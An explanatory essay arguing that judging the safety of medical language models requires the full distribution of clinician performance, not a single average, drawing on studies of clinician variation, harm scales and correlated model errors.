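# Human baselines for medical AI: why judging a model's safety needs a distribution of clinician performance

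## What is a human baseline, and why would a safety judgement need one?

A human baseline is the measured performance of people who do the same task as the artificial intelligence (AI) system under test and are scored in the same way. In medicine, the people are clinicians (doctors, nurses and others who treat patients), and the systems are now mostly large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and answer questions in prose. Patients and doctors already turn to these models for advice. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of American patients who ask chatbots medical questions at 43 million a month. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of American physicians who use language models at 66%.

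Researchers who test the safety of this advice usually report a failure rate. In late 2024, Draelos and colleagues put 222 everyday questions, such as how to treat a baby with a high fever, to four public chatbots. Physicians judged 5% of the best chatbot's answers unsafe, and about 13% of the answers from each of the two worst. "Unsafe" meant that some part of the answer could harm a patient who acted on it. Newer models have since replaced all four, but a failure rate is still hard to interpret on its own. Draelos and colleagues multiply the 5% by the number of users and get more than two million unsafe answers a month. Physicians give unsafe answers too, though, and the team concedes that nobody knows how often. It guesses that the physicians' rate is far below 5%, because a physician usually knows the patient and can open the medical record. That may well be true of ordinary practice,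 but the comparison needs a measured rate.

Dennstädt, Schmerder and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, took such a measurement in radiation oncology, the treatment of cancer with radiation. Three senior specialists and a language model answered the same 50 questions from daily practice. Other physicians then reviewed the answers without being told who or what had written them, though they guessed the source correctly about three times in four. They marked 16% of the model's answers and 13% of the specialists' answers as potentially harmful. Without the specialists' figure, the model's would look alarming. The questions and reviewers differed from those of Draelos and colleagues, so the 13% doesn't refute their guess about primary care, but it does make "far below five percent" a risky assumption about experienced doctors writing short answers.

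The model and the people it is compared with must do the same task. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for measuring general machine intelligence, specifies the same instructions, response format and access to outside tools. It recommends a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That would be the wrong population for medical advice, because the alternative to the model is normally a clinician.

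### Taking the test, grading it and setting it

Most of these studies involve clinicians, but often not as test takers, the only role that produces a human baseline. A test taker gets the case and writes an answer, just as the model does. A grader scores answers that someone or something else wrote. A clinician who sets the reference standard decides what the right answer or the appropriate actions are, often by writing a rubric, a case-specific scoring list that gives or removes credit for particular statements or actions.

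NOHARM, Wu and colleagues' benchmark, uses clinicians for all three jobs. Its 100 core cases come from electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice.

- A panel of 29 physicians set the standard. Three of them rated each of 4,249 possible actions on a nine-point scale, and on the appropriate and inappropriate actions their ratings fell within a three-point band 95.5% of the time.
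- Three physicians supplied 1,410 labels by hand to check the language model that did the grading. The model's agreement with them was 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The physicians' agreement with one another was 0.78.
- Another 101 physicians, all generalists, took the test, with six cases each.

The 95.5% is the figure most likely to mislead. Experts were shown a list of options, and the figure measures how far they agreed on what should happen. It doesn't measure how many of those options a doctor would think of when given an empty text box.

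An invented case shows how agreement between experts can be mistaken for a human baseline. A man of 70 has had a new headache at one temple for two weeks, and his jaw aches when he chews. Three specialists write the reference standard and all agree that he needs steroids today, because an inflamed artery could blind him. Ten general practitioners take the test, and four of them order blood tests but forget the steroids. Two graders read the ten answers and agree on every one. A language model, run ten times on the same case, forgets the steroids three times. The model failed 30% of the time and the general practitioners 40%, but someone who reads only that the clinicians "agreed 100%" will conclude that the model is far worse than a doctor.

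A medical test can involve many physicians without providing evidence of how well physicians would answer its questions. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote rubrics for HealthBench, a large medical test from OpenAI, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports that HealthBench's files hold 60,896 physician grades of model answers. A much smaller study can provide evidence of physicians' own performance if some clinicians answer the questions and others grade the answers. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, local clinicians in Rwanda answered the questions, and six senior clinicians graded their answers alongside those of five models.

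Clinicians outside the group that set the standard may also disagree with it. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* summarises a widely reported test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product. Three physicians independently set the correct level of urgency for 60 written cases, and the product recommended too little urgency in 52% of true emergencies. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) reexamined the released data and found that the 52% figure was based on four cases, each in 16 variants. Most of the failures came from two versions of one asthma case.

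Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran other models on the same 60 cases and had a physician audit some of the answers. On 15 contested answers, the urgency the physician thought appropriate fell within the official range only six times. The team followed up those 15 because the labels conflicted, so the result doesn't estimate how doctors in general would score. But it does mean that a competent doctor could "fail" some of this test, and we would need a human baseline to know how often.

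### What counts as harm

A model can endanger a patient by recommending something inappropriate (harm of commission) or by failing to recommend something needed (harm of omission). Both terms refer to potential harm. The distinction is old in patient safety. WHO's *Conceptual Framework for the International Classification for Patient Safety* (2009) illustrates it with bowel cancer screening that starts with a test for hidden blood. Going straight to a colonoscopy is an error of commission, and never arranging the test is an error of omission.

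Counting only errors of commission or only errors of omission can greatly change how safe a model appears. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of six language models, scored the two separately. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.09 for commission and 1.13 for omission, so counting only commission, or bad advice, would have made it look nearly harmless. In NOHARM, omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors.

Whether a harm counts as severe depends on the scale used, and scales differ. WHO grades harm as none, mild, moderate, severe or death. Harm is severe if it requires life-saving or other major treatment, shortens life expectancy, or causes major permanent or long-term damage. Wu and colleagues used a version of these grades in their nine-point scale for rating actions. A score of 9 means that omitting the action could cause severe harm, and a score of 1 means that taking it could. Scores of 8 and 2 are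 the equivalents for moderate harm, and 7 and 3 for mild harm. Scores of 4 to 6 are for actions of uncertain value. Wu and colleagues counted an error as severe only if all three raters judged it severe, and otherwise counted it one tier lower.

Other researchers define levels of harm differently. Cooper, Williams and colleagues (2018), in *Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care*, found 21 classification systems in use. Among those designed for primary care, four treated a hospital admission as a sign of severe harm and two as a sign of moderate harm. A "severe harm rate" from one study therefore can't be directly compared with a rate of the same name from another.

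Nearly all the rates in this field also measure potential harm rather than actual injury. Nobody gave the man with the headache the model's advice and checked whether he lost his sight. Bad advice can fail to cause injury for many reasons, such as the patient ignoring it, a pharmacist noticing the wrong dose, or the illness clearing up by itself. WHO's definition of a safety incident covers events that "could have resulted, or did result" in unnecessary harm, and it separates a near miss, which never reaches the patient, from an incident that reaches the patient but does no damage. Wu and colleagues therefore warn against reading their results as real-world event rates. Their automated grader was also strict, and often marked an action as omitted when the answer implied it but did not state it.

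The strongest practical reason for a human baseline is probably that a rate of potential harm depends on the cases, the rubric and the strictness of the grader. It therefore makes little sense to compare that rate with the rate at which hospitals actually injure people. The natural comparison is with clinicians who took the same test under the same rubric and grader.

### Mean, spread, percentile rank and tail

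Suppose five clinicians and a model each answer the same 100 cases, and the model's answers could cause severe harm in 9 of them. The clinicians below are invented.

| Clinician | Cases with potential for severe harm (of 100) | Difference from the mean | Does the model do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −6 | No |
| B | 6 | −4 | No |
| C | 7 | −3 | No |
| D | 8 | −2 | No |
| E | 25 | +15 | Yes |

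The five results form a distribution. Their mean, or average, is 50 divided by 5, which is 10. Their spread is how far apart they lie. It can be expressed as a range, here 4 to 25, or as a standard deviation, which summarises the typical distance from the mean and is about 8.5 here. The model's percentile rank is the share of clinicians it outperforms, which is one out of five, or 20%. The tail is the far end of the distribution, in this case the end with the most errors, where E is the only clinician. The model is therefore slightly safer than the average clinician but less safe than four of the five.

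The same comparison can be made with real data. In the study by Dennstädt and colleagues, the three radiation oncologists gave 4, 7 and 8 potentially harmful answers out of 50. The model gave 8, as many as the specialist who gave the most.

A published standard deviation may not describe differences between clinicians. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a study from Kenya, clinicians averaged 3.16 for keeping the extent of possible harm small, with a standard deviation of 1.07, while the models scored above 4.25. A spread that large in the ratings can come from hard cases as well as from weak clinicians.

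### Other yardsticks

A model can be compared with doing nothing, the lowest bar, as well as with clinicians. Wu and colleagues scored an imaginary adviser who never recommends anything and found potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, all of it by omission. Every model they tested did better, with rates between 2.9% and 24.6%. That is more reassuring for a patient who can't get an appointment for months, for whom doing nothing may be the real alternative, than for one who is seeing a doctor tomorrow.

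At the other extreme is the ideal specialist answer, which is the reference standard itself. It scores perfectly by definition, and no working doctor can be expected to match it on every case. A softer version is an imagined good doctor. Draelos and colleagues told their graders to call an answer acceptable if it reached the level of a board-certified physician in the relevant specialty, but they collected no answers from such physicians. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, points out that real performance can fall far short of this ideal. He cites a 2023 comparison in which raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, against 22% of those that physicians had posted on the forum Reddit. The physicians' replies averaged 52 words, and some were a single curt sentence. A quick forum reply is a poor guide to how the same doctor performs at work, so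 a baseline taken from real doctors can also be too low.

A third option is a fixed ceiling on errors. A regulator could rule that no more than one answer in 100 may have the potential to cause severe harm, however well or badly doctors do. This would avoid excusing a dangerous model on the grounds that people are dangerous too. But the right number is hard to choose. One in 100 might be too lax for questions about a blocked nose and unattainable for the difficult cases that generalists send to specialists. WHO's definition of safety doesn't include a number. It refers to reducing the risk of unnecessary harm to an acceptable minimum, given current knowledge, resources and context, "weighed against the risk of non-treatment or other treatment".

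Earlier models can also serve as a reference point. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI systems have dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, allows this where there is no human baseline, but requires developers to justify the substitute. Even where there is a human baseline, matching it may not be enough. Dennstädt and colleagues, whose model performed close to the level of their specialists, argue that a system involved in treating individual cancer patients should perform well above the level of some physicians.

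Evaluators who compare a model with humans commonly reduce human performance to a single number. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) describes comparison with a human "average" as frequent in AI testing generally, and notes that the result depends on which people and tasks are included. For medical advice, the practical question is whether one figure for clinicians is enough to judge a model's safety, or whether that takes the separate results of many clinicians, including the best and the worst.

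## How much do clinicians differ on the same task?

Competent clinicians differ in how well they perform the same task, so their average isn't enough to judge a model by. The size of these differences is harder to determine than the published ranges suggest. Some of the most widely reused ranges show variation among individual answers rather than among clinicians, and most ranges come from tests of diagnosis or overall quality that didn't count potential harms.

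### Two trials with written cases

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. They were generalists and emergency doctors, and about half were residents, who are still training in their specialty. For each case they named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each one, picked the most likely and proposed up to three next steps. Half, chosen at random, could use GPT-4, an OpenAI model since superseded, while the rest had only conventional resources, such as search engines and medical reference sites. Two graders scored each case without knowing which group it came from. The median score in the group with only conventional resources was 74%, and the middle half of that group's scores ran from 63% to 84%.

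In the team's second trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 92 physicians answered questions about management, such as which tests to order and how to treat. These questions often have no single right answer. For example, a lump found by chance on a lung scan may call for an immediate biopsy if the patient is unlikely to come back, but only for repeat scans if the patient has little time left to live. Physicians using conventional resources had a median score of 34%, and the middle half scored between 23% and 48%.

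The median score of 34% is not a failing grade, because Goh and colleagues set no cut-off for good care. For each case, a panel of five experts wrote as thorough a rubric as it could, with points for every answer it thought reasonable, so a doctor with a sound plan and a terse style would score badly. The rubric deducted no points for wrong answers, even if a doctor added a dangerous drug to a sensible plan. The spread in scores therefore does not directly measure how much doctors differ in recommending harmful care.

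Like the ratings from Kenya, both ranges are calculated across individual responses, so they mix differences between physicians with differences between cases. In the diagnosis trial, the 25 physicians without GPT-4 completed 119 cases between them, and the 74% is the median of those 119 scores. In the management trial, 46 physicians produced 197 scores.

Suppose two doctors each answer two cases, and the four scores are 84, 84, 64 and 64. The median and range of these scores don't show whether one doctor is better than the other. Both doctors may have scored 84 on an easy case and 64 on a hard one, which would make them equally good. It's also possible that one doctor scored 84 twice and the other scored 64 twice, in which case it matters a great deal which of them a patient sees.

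The sample-size calculation for the diagnosis trial gives a rough idea of how much of the spread in scores lay between physicians. Goh and colleagues assumed that scores would have a standard deviation of 16.2 points, and that differences between physicians would account for 5% to 15% of the variance (the square of the standard deviation). The standard deviation of physicians' own long-run averages would then be between 16.2 × √0.05, or 3.6 points, and 16.2 × √0.15, or 6.3 points. If those averages follow a bell curve, the middle half of physicians would span only 5 to 8 points, compared with 21 points for the middle half of responses. These planning assumptions could be wrong, but reading "63% to 84%" as the range of ordinary doctors probably makes their differences look more than twice as large as they are. Seniority made little difference in the group without GPT-4, where the median was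 75% for fully trained physicians and 74% for residents.

Other researchers have reused these scores to judge newer models. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, compared OpenAI's o1-preview with the physicians from both trials and reported the same per-case ranges. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a commentary in *Nature Medicine*, lists the human results as 74% (a median) and 35.7% (a mean), with no spread for either.

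### The same questions for everyone

When clinicians all answer the same questions and researchers report each question separately, differences in case difficulty can't explain the spread in answers. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) ran such a survey in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*. They asked 553 American primary care practitioners, most of them physicians, to estimate the probability of disease in four common scenarios, before a test and after a positive or negative result. An expert panel worked out the correct ranges from published research.

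| Scenario and test result | Range supported by evidence | Median estimate | Middle half of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, after a negative chest X-ray | 10–19% | 50% | 30–80% |
| Breast cancer, after a positive mammogram | 3–9% | 50% | 30–80% |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, after a positive stress test | 2–11% | 70% | 50–90% |
| Urinary infection, after a positive urine culture | 0–8.3% | 80% | 30–95% |

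The middle half of practitioners' estimates for urinary infection spanned 65 percentage points. Professional grade explains little of this spread. After the positive culture, the middle half ran from 40% to 98% among fully trained physicians and from 25% to 95% among residents.

The practitioners also reported what they would do, which is more relevant to safety. The patient with the positive culture was a 65-year-old man with smelly urine but no pain or difficulty urinating. Seventy-one percent of practitioners would have given him antibiotics, although the chance that he had an infection was at most 8.3%. For the patient with suspected pneumonia and a negative X-ray, 72.5% would have prescribed antibiotics. A model that prescribed antibiotics in both cases would match most of these practitioners and quite possibly be wrong.

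Clinicians can also agree closely on a wrong answer, so a narrow spread is not evidence that they are safe. Morgan and colleagues described a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that catches every case but gives a false alarm in 5% of healthy people. They asked clinicians how likely someone with a positive result was to have the disease. Among 1,000 people there would be one true positive and about 50 false ones, so the correct answer is about 1 in 51, or 2%. The median answer was 95%, and the middle half of answers ranged from 95% to 100%.

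Some of the variation probably comes from the response format. Comments from participants suggested that many practitioners don't think in probabilities, and a doctor who writes "80%" may just mean "likely". Each person answered each question only once, so we can't tell from the survey whether a doctor always overestimates or guessed badly that day. But the general tendency to overestimate seems robust. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* found it in all six scenarios put to 414 family physicians in Istanbul.

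A longer test measures each person more reliably. In *Assessment of Resident and AI Chatbot Performance on the University of Toronto*, 321 family medicine residents took the same 108-question exam in October 2022. They averaged 56.9%, and individual scores ranged from 41.7% to 72.2%, a gap of 33 questions. Because each score belongs to one person and everyone answered the same questions, this is a true distribution of clinician performance. However, chance still widens the range in a group that large, and the residents were at different stages of training. The exam also tested knowledge, and someone who knows less will not necessarily give more dangerous advice.

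### Radiologists in routine screening

The best figures from ordinary practice are probably those for radiologists who read screening mammograms, which are breast X-rays of women without symptoms. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium (BCSC), a network of American registries, matches each reading with any cancer diagnosed in the following year. Researchers can then calculate each radiologist's sensitivity (the share of cancers they flagged) and specificity (the share of women without cancer they cleared).

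BCSC's *Benchmarks for Sensitivity, Specificity, & False Negative Rate for Screening Mammography Exams* cover 2007 to 2013. Among 104 radiologists who had each read the mammograms of at least 30 women with cancer, median sensitivity was 88%. It was 80.7% at the 10th percentile and 93.8% at the 90th, so a radiologist at the 10th percentile missed about 19% of cancers, roughly three times the 6% missed by one at the 90th. For specificity, which BCSC calculated for 249 radiologists, the 10th and 90th percentiles were 82.6% and 94.1%, which is about a threefold difference in false alarms. The radiologists who missed the most cancers were not necessarily the ones who raised the most false alarms, because those who call back more women for further tests tend to catch more cancers but also frighten more healthy people.

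American clinics have since largely moved to tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that builds a three-dimensional image, but radiologists still differ. In *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee (2023) reported that the middle half of radiologists had sensitivities between 83.3% and 92.9% on readings from 2011 to 2018. Measured against ranges that experts had earlier judged acceptable, more than 90% of radiologists had acceptable sensitivity, although this only required exceeding a low threshold of 75%. Only about a third were within the acceptable range on every measure. In BCSC's *Performance Measures*, which extend the data to 2021, 94.3% of radiologists had acceptable sensitivity, but only 71.5% called back an acceptable share of women.

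Screening figures have their own weaknesses as a measure of how much radiologists differ. Each radiologist reads different women's images, and some get harder cases than others. Cancer is also rare in screening, and *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* points out that small numbers make an individual's results imprecise. Onega and colleagues calculated sensitivity for anyone who had detected at least ten cancers by tomosynthesis. A radiologist who had detected ten and missed one would have a sensitivity of 91%, and a second miss would lower it to 83%. That drop is nearly as large as the range covering the middle half of radiologists. The problem affects the earlier figures less because they used a minimum of 30 cancers.

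Leaving out radiologists who read few images may have the opposite effect, by excluding some of the weaker performers. Of the 525 radiologists in the data, only 84 had read enough tomosynthesis images to be included. *A machine learning model based on readers' characteristics to predict their performances* gives some idea of how a broader group would perform. It used results from 905 radiologists and breast physicians who read sets of test images at workshops. Those who normally read fewer than 20 cases a week had an average sensitivity of 75.5%, against 85.5% for those who read more than 200. The standard deviation among all the radiologists was about 15 points, though some of that variation comes from differences between the test sets used at the nine workshops.

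### Eight physicians and one company's system

*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies of language models that report results for individual clinicians. It tested Doctorina, a system of several language models meant for patients to use directly. The company behind Doctorina, A.I. Doctor Medical Assist of Cyprus, ran the study, and six of the nine authors declared ties to the product.

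Eight physicians in Warsaw, five specialists and three residents, each worked through 30 invented primary care cases from a pool of 150. They questioned a simulated patient by text, then gave a diagnosis and a plan, without access to reference material. Doctorina did the same for all 150 cases. Its main diagnosis was right in 82% of cases, compared with 57% for the physicians.

When Nkansah and colleagues compared Doctorina with each physician on that physician's own cases, Doctorina's lead ranged from 6.7 to 46.7 percentage points, or from two to 14 more correct diagnoses out of 30. If the company had recruited only one of these physicians, it could have reported anything from a near tie to a large lead, depending on which one.

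It is unclear how much of this 40-point gap reflects lasting differences in skill. With only 30 cases, a score near 57% has a standard error of about nine points, and the physicians didn't all see the same cases. The lead also needs independent confirmation, because the reviewers could see whether an answer came from a physician or from Doctorina. The same reviewers rated 6.0% of the physicians' treatment plans and 1.3% of Doctorina's as very poor, which the guidelines defined as highly likely to make the patient worse. This is much closer to a measure of safety than diagnostic accuracy is, but the 6.0% is an average over the eight physicians.

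### Clinicians as graders

Physicians also differ when they grade answers they didn't write. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed grades from 186 physicians. Each grade was one physician's yes-or-no judgement of whether a model's answer met a particular criterion. Usually two physicians judged the same answer against the same criterion. The graders disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

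To find out where the variation came from, Borgohain and Mariathas treated each grade as the sum of four parts: an overall average, an adjustment for how lenient the physician was, an adjustment for how easy the criterion was to meet, and a remainder. The physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variance in the grades, and the criterion explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was case-level variation.

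Part of that remainder arises because some model answers met the criterion and others didn't. Physicians may also differ in ways that general leniency doesn't capture, such as being strict about chest pain but relaxed about rashes. And the same physician may grade differently from one day to the next. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't separate lasting disagreements from passing ones. Missing information seems to cause some of the disagreement. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguously worded. They disagreed in 13.4% of cases where the medicine was uncertain, hardly more than the 13.2% for questions with no uncertainty.

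Even in grading, physicians differ more than the 2.4% might suggest. The variance between physicians was 0.0043, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.066. The average pass rate was around 76%, so a fairly lenient physician would pass about 82% of answers and a fairly strict one about 69%.

The 2.4% is an even worse guide to how physicians perform when they take the test themselves. Two doctors who both approve of steroids for the man with the headache when they see the suggestion might not both have thought of them on their own.

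Doctors can also differ greatly in safety when the differences between them account for only a small share of the variance. Suppose half of all doctors make a severe error in 5% of cases and the other half in 15%. The average rate is 10%, so the total variance of this yes-or-no outcome is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Each doctor's rate is 5 points from the average, so the variance between doctors is 0.05² = 0.0025, or 2.8% of the total. That share is about the same as the figure for HealthBench's graders, yet a patient who sees a doctor from the worse half is three times as likely to experience a severe error as one who sees a doctor from the better half.

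## What does a single human figure leave out?

Two groups of clinicians can have the same average error rate and still lead to opposite verdicts on the same model. In an invented example with two groups of 100 clinicians, every clinician in group A makes a severe error in 10% of cases. In group B, 80 clinicians do so in 5% of cases and the other 20 in 30%, so the mean is also 10% (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30%). A model makes severe errors in 8% of the same cases. These are exact long-run rates, so none of the differences are due to chance.

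| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Severe error rates | All 100 clinicians at 10% | 80 at 5%, 20 at 30% |
| Mean | 10% | 10% |
| Median | 10% | 5% |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 10 points |
| Clinicians who do worse than the model | 100 | 20 |

The model is safer than every clinician in group A but more dangerous than 80 of the 100 clinicians in group B. The means don't show this difference, because in both comparisons they are 10% for clinicians and 8% for the model. The choice of average also matters, since a researcher who reported group B's median would conclude that the model is less safe than the typical clinician.

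Group B is deliberately more uneven than the radiologists were. Its weaker clinicians make six times as many errors as the rest, whereas low-ranking radiologists missed about three times as many cancers as high-ranking ones.

### The case for using only the mean

A health service that only wants to harm fewer patients has a good reason to ignore the spread in clinicians' error rates. Suppose the model replaces a clinician drawn at random. Before the change, a patient's risk of a severe error is the average across the clinicians they might have seen, which is 10% in both groups. Afterwards it is 8%, so both groups have 2 fewer severe errors per 100 cases.

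If r₁ to r₁₀₀ are the clinicians' error rates and m is the model's, the expected change is m − (r₁ + … + r₁₀₀)/100, which depends only on m and the mean of the clinicians' rates. In group B, 80 of every 100 patients face a risk 3 percentage points higher, which adds 2.4 errors, and the other 20 face a risk 22 points lower, which removes 4.4. The net effect is again 2 fewer errors.

Replacing physicians with AI is now a plausible scenario. According to a *JAMA* essay that Medical Economics reported on in August 2026, AI working alone is expected to outperform physicians in at least some parts of medicine, quite possibly within a few years, and physicians who step in to correct it may make care worse. If a health service handed over a whole task for these reasons, the mean would be the right figure to compare.

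The figure would have to be the mean per patient, though, and studies usually report a mean per clinician or per answer. Suppose the 20 weaker clinicians in group B each see half as many patients as their colleagues. The average patient's risk is then (80 × 5% + 10 × 30%) ÷ 90, or 7.8%, and handing everything to the model would do slightly more harm than good. If they see twice as many patients as their colleagues, the average risk is 13.3%. A link between workload and skill is quite plausible. In the mammography workshops, for example, those who normally read few images missed more cancers. Readers can't correct for workload when a study gives only a single figure for all clinicians.

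### When replacement is not random

In practice, patients won't switch to the model from all clinicians equally. A patient in group B who switches from one of the 80 better clinicians goes from a 5% risk of a severe error to 8%, or 3 more severe errors per 100 cases. A patient who switches from one of the other 20 goes from 30% to 8%, or 22 fewer per 100.

The overall effect therefore depends on whose patients switch.

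| The model takes over from | Severe errors per 100 cases, group A | Severe errors per 100 cases, group B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 10 |
| All 100 clinicians | 8 | 8 |
| 20 clinicians (in group B, the weaker ones) | 9.6 | 5.6 |
| 80 clinicians (in group B, the better ones) | 8.4 | 12.4 |

In group A, every version of the change reduces harm. In group B, replacing only the weaker clinicians is much better than replacing everyone, and replacing only the better ones is worse than replacing no one. The model breaks even if 12% of the patients it takes over come from the weaker clinicians, since 0.12 × 22 = 0.88 × 3. Random replacement gives 20%, well above that. But if a hospital introduced the model in its best-run department because the staff there were keenest to try it, the weaker clinicians' share could easily fall below 12%.

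The same arithmetic applies to a single patient. Someone in group B who knows nothing about their doctor faces a 10% risk and would be safer with the model, so the mean is enough to make that choice. Someone who is more than 88% sure that their doctor is one of the better ones would be safer staying with that doctor.

Mazurowski (2021), in *Do We Expect More from Radiology AI than from Radiologists?*, raises the possibility of targeted replacement. Radiologists who perform above average at a task would keep doing it, while an AI of average ability would replace those below average, who would move to other work. He notes that this would certainly improve overall performance. In group B, using an AI with a 10% error rate this way would reduce the total to 6 severe errors per 100 cases, even though replacing every radiologist with it would not reduce errors.

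Weaker clinicians are hard to identify because, as Mazurowski points out, radiologists rarely take tests with many cases and an established right answer. A hospital can use an anonymous research sample to estimate how much it might gain from targeting them, but not to work out which of its own staff to replace. A hospital that did know could retrain them instead. If training brought the 20 up to the level of their colleagues, the mean would fall to 5%, and the model would no longer look like an improvement. Group A has no stronger clinicians for the others to learn from.

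### A minimum standard of competence

People also ask whether a model is good enough to practise at all, as they would of a newly qualified doctor. Mazurowski says the usual test is whether the AI matches the average or median radiologist. He considers this fair for comparing AI with radiologists as a group but not with individuals, because no individual radiologist has to reach the average, and about half would fail if they did.

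About half of clinicians perform worse than the median, and the same is true of the mean when scores are symmetrical. In group B, only 20 clinicians in 100 perform worse than the mean, and none perform close to it, so the mean is an odd standard to set. A model with an error rate of 10% would pass, despite making twice as many severe errors as most clinicians in the group.

If the standard is what the profession accepts from its own members, the weaker end of the distribution matters most. In group A the worst accepted rate is 10%. In group B it is 30%, if the medical authorities know about the 20 weaker clinicians and let them practise. If the authorities don't know, the 30% reflects a failure of supervision and would be a terrible standard for a model. A distribution shows how clinicians currently perform, but someone still has to decide what level of performance is tolerable.

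### Errors of different kinds

The expected-harm argument also assumes that all severe errors are equally harmful. Suppose that clinicians make ten severe errors per 100 cases, nine omissions and one commission, while the model makes eight, four of each. Suppose also that commissions, such as giving the wrong drug, do twice as much harm on average as omissions. If an omission counts as 1 and a commission as 2, the clinicians' total is 11 and the model's is 12, so the model does more harm despite making fewer errors.

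Some evidence suggests that clinicians and models differ in their mix of errors. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, the Kenyan clinicians often left out critical information, while the models gave fuller answers. The models also wrote much more, which may explain part of the difference.

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested how closely the number of errors tracks their seriousness. They gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice questions in radiology. A radiologist had marked wrong options as high-risk if they could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. Without access to outside sources, the models answered 26.5% of the questions wrong on average and chose a high-risk option in 12.0% of the questions,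 so fewer than half of their wrong answers were high-risk.

Wind and colleagues then gave the models material from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference. With a single set of retrieved passages, average accuracy was 76.0% and the high-risk error rate was 9.6%. With a report from a multi-step search, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the high-risk error rate also rose, to 10.3%, a small increase of about one or two questions in 200. High-risk errors that the models repeated consistently when asked again increased more clearly, from 5.7% to 8.0%. No clinicians took this test, so the results can't show whether their errors are more or less serious than the models'. The results do show that accuracy can improve while high-risk errors become more common.

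A single human figure combines errors of different kinds and severity, and testing more clinicians doesn't separate them. That requires a separate rate for each kind and severity of error. To estimate total harm, the mean of each rate across clinicians is enough.

### One model and many patients

A single model may give thousands of patients the same wrong advice, whereas a clinician's blind spot affects only that clinician's patients. Suppose that 100,000 patients are split evenly among 100 conditions. Each clinician in group A mishandles ten conditions, but the ten vary between clinicians, so the group mishandles about 100 of the 1,000 cases of any given condition. The model mishandles the same eight conditions for every patient who has them.

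The clinicians make 10,000 severe errors in total and the model makes 8,000, so the model still makes 2 fewer per 100 cases. However, all 8,000 fall on patients with those eight conditions, none of whom gets safe advice. Asking the same model for a second opinion doesn't help, because the error rate stays at 8%, whereas two randomly chosen clinicians who err independently would both be wrong in only 10% × 10%, or 1%, of cases.

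Real models sometimes repeat their errors in this way. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested Gemma 2, a small model from Google, on 200 medical questions, each asked in five different styles. On 77 of them, the model chose the same wrong option all five times. A clinician might well take such consistency for confidence. Gemma 2 is dated, and a stronger model would get far fewer questions wrong, but it could repeat its remaining errors just as consistently.

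A patient could ask a different model instead. How much this helps depends on whether the models make the same mistakes, and the evidence on that is mixed.

- In the radiology test by Wind and colleagues, all 34 models got one question wrong, and 33 of them chose a high-risk option. Fifteen questions each drew high-risk errors from more than half of the models.
- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on general multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against 33% for random guesses. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies.
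- *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical test with rubrics, compared the 100 cases on which each of several models scored worst and found little overlap.

The response format may explain some of the conflict, since a written answer can lose points in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer. The standard of comparison also matters. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that a claim that models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. If a question has one especially tempting wrong answer, even unrelated models will often pick it, so 33% is too low an expectation.

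Clinicians share errors too. When 71% of practitioners would give antibiotics to a man who almost certainly doesn't need them, a second doctor will often repeat the first one's mistake. So the contrast between one model and many independent clinicians is a matter of degree. But physicians and models do seem to make different mistakes. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared five models from 2023 and 2024 with physicians on 2,133 written cases. When a model failed to list the correct diagnosis, an individual physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model. When both members of a pair were wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong diagnosis if both were models than if one was a model and the other a physician.

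Zöller and colleagues also report that the five models combined did better than 85% of the physicians on the cases those physicians had solved. That percentile is rough, because many of the physicians had solved only one or a few cases. Physicians often had the right diagnosis when a model didn't, which is easy to miss from the average or the percentile.

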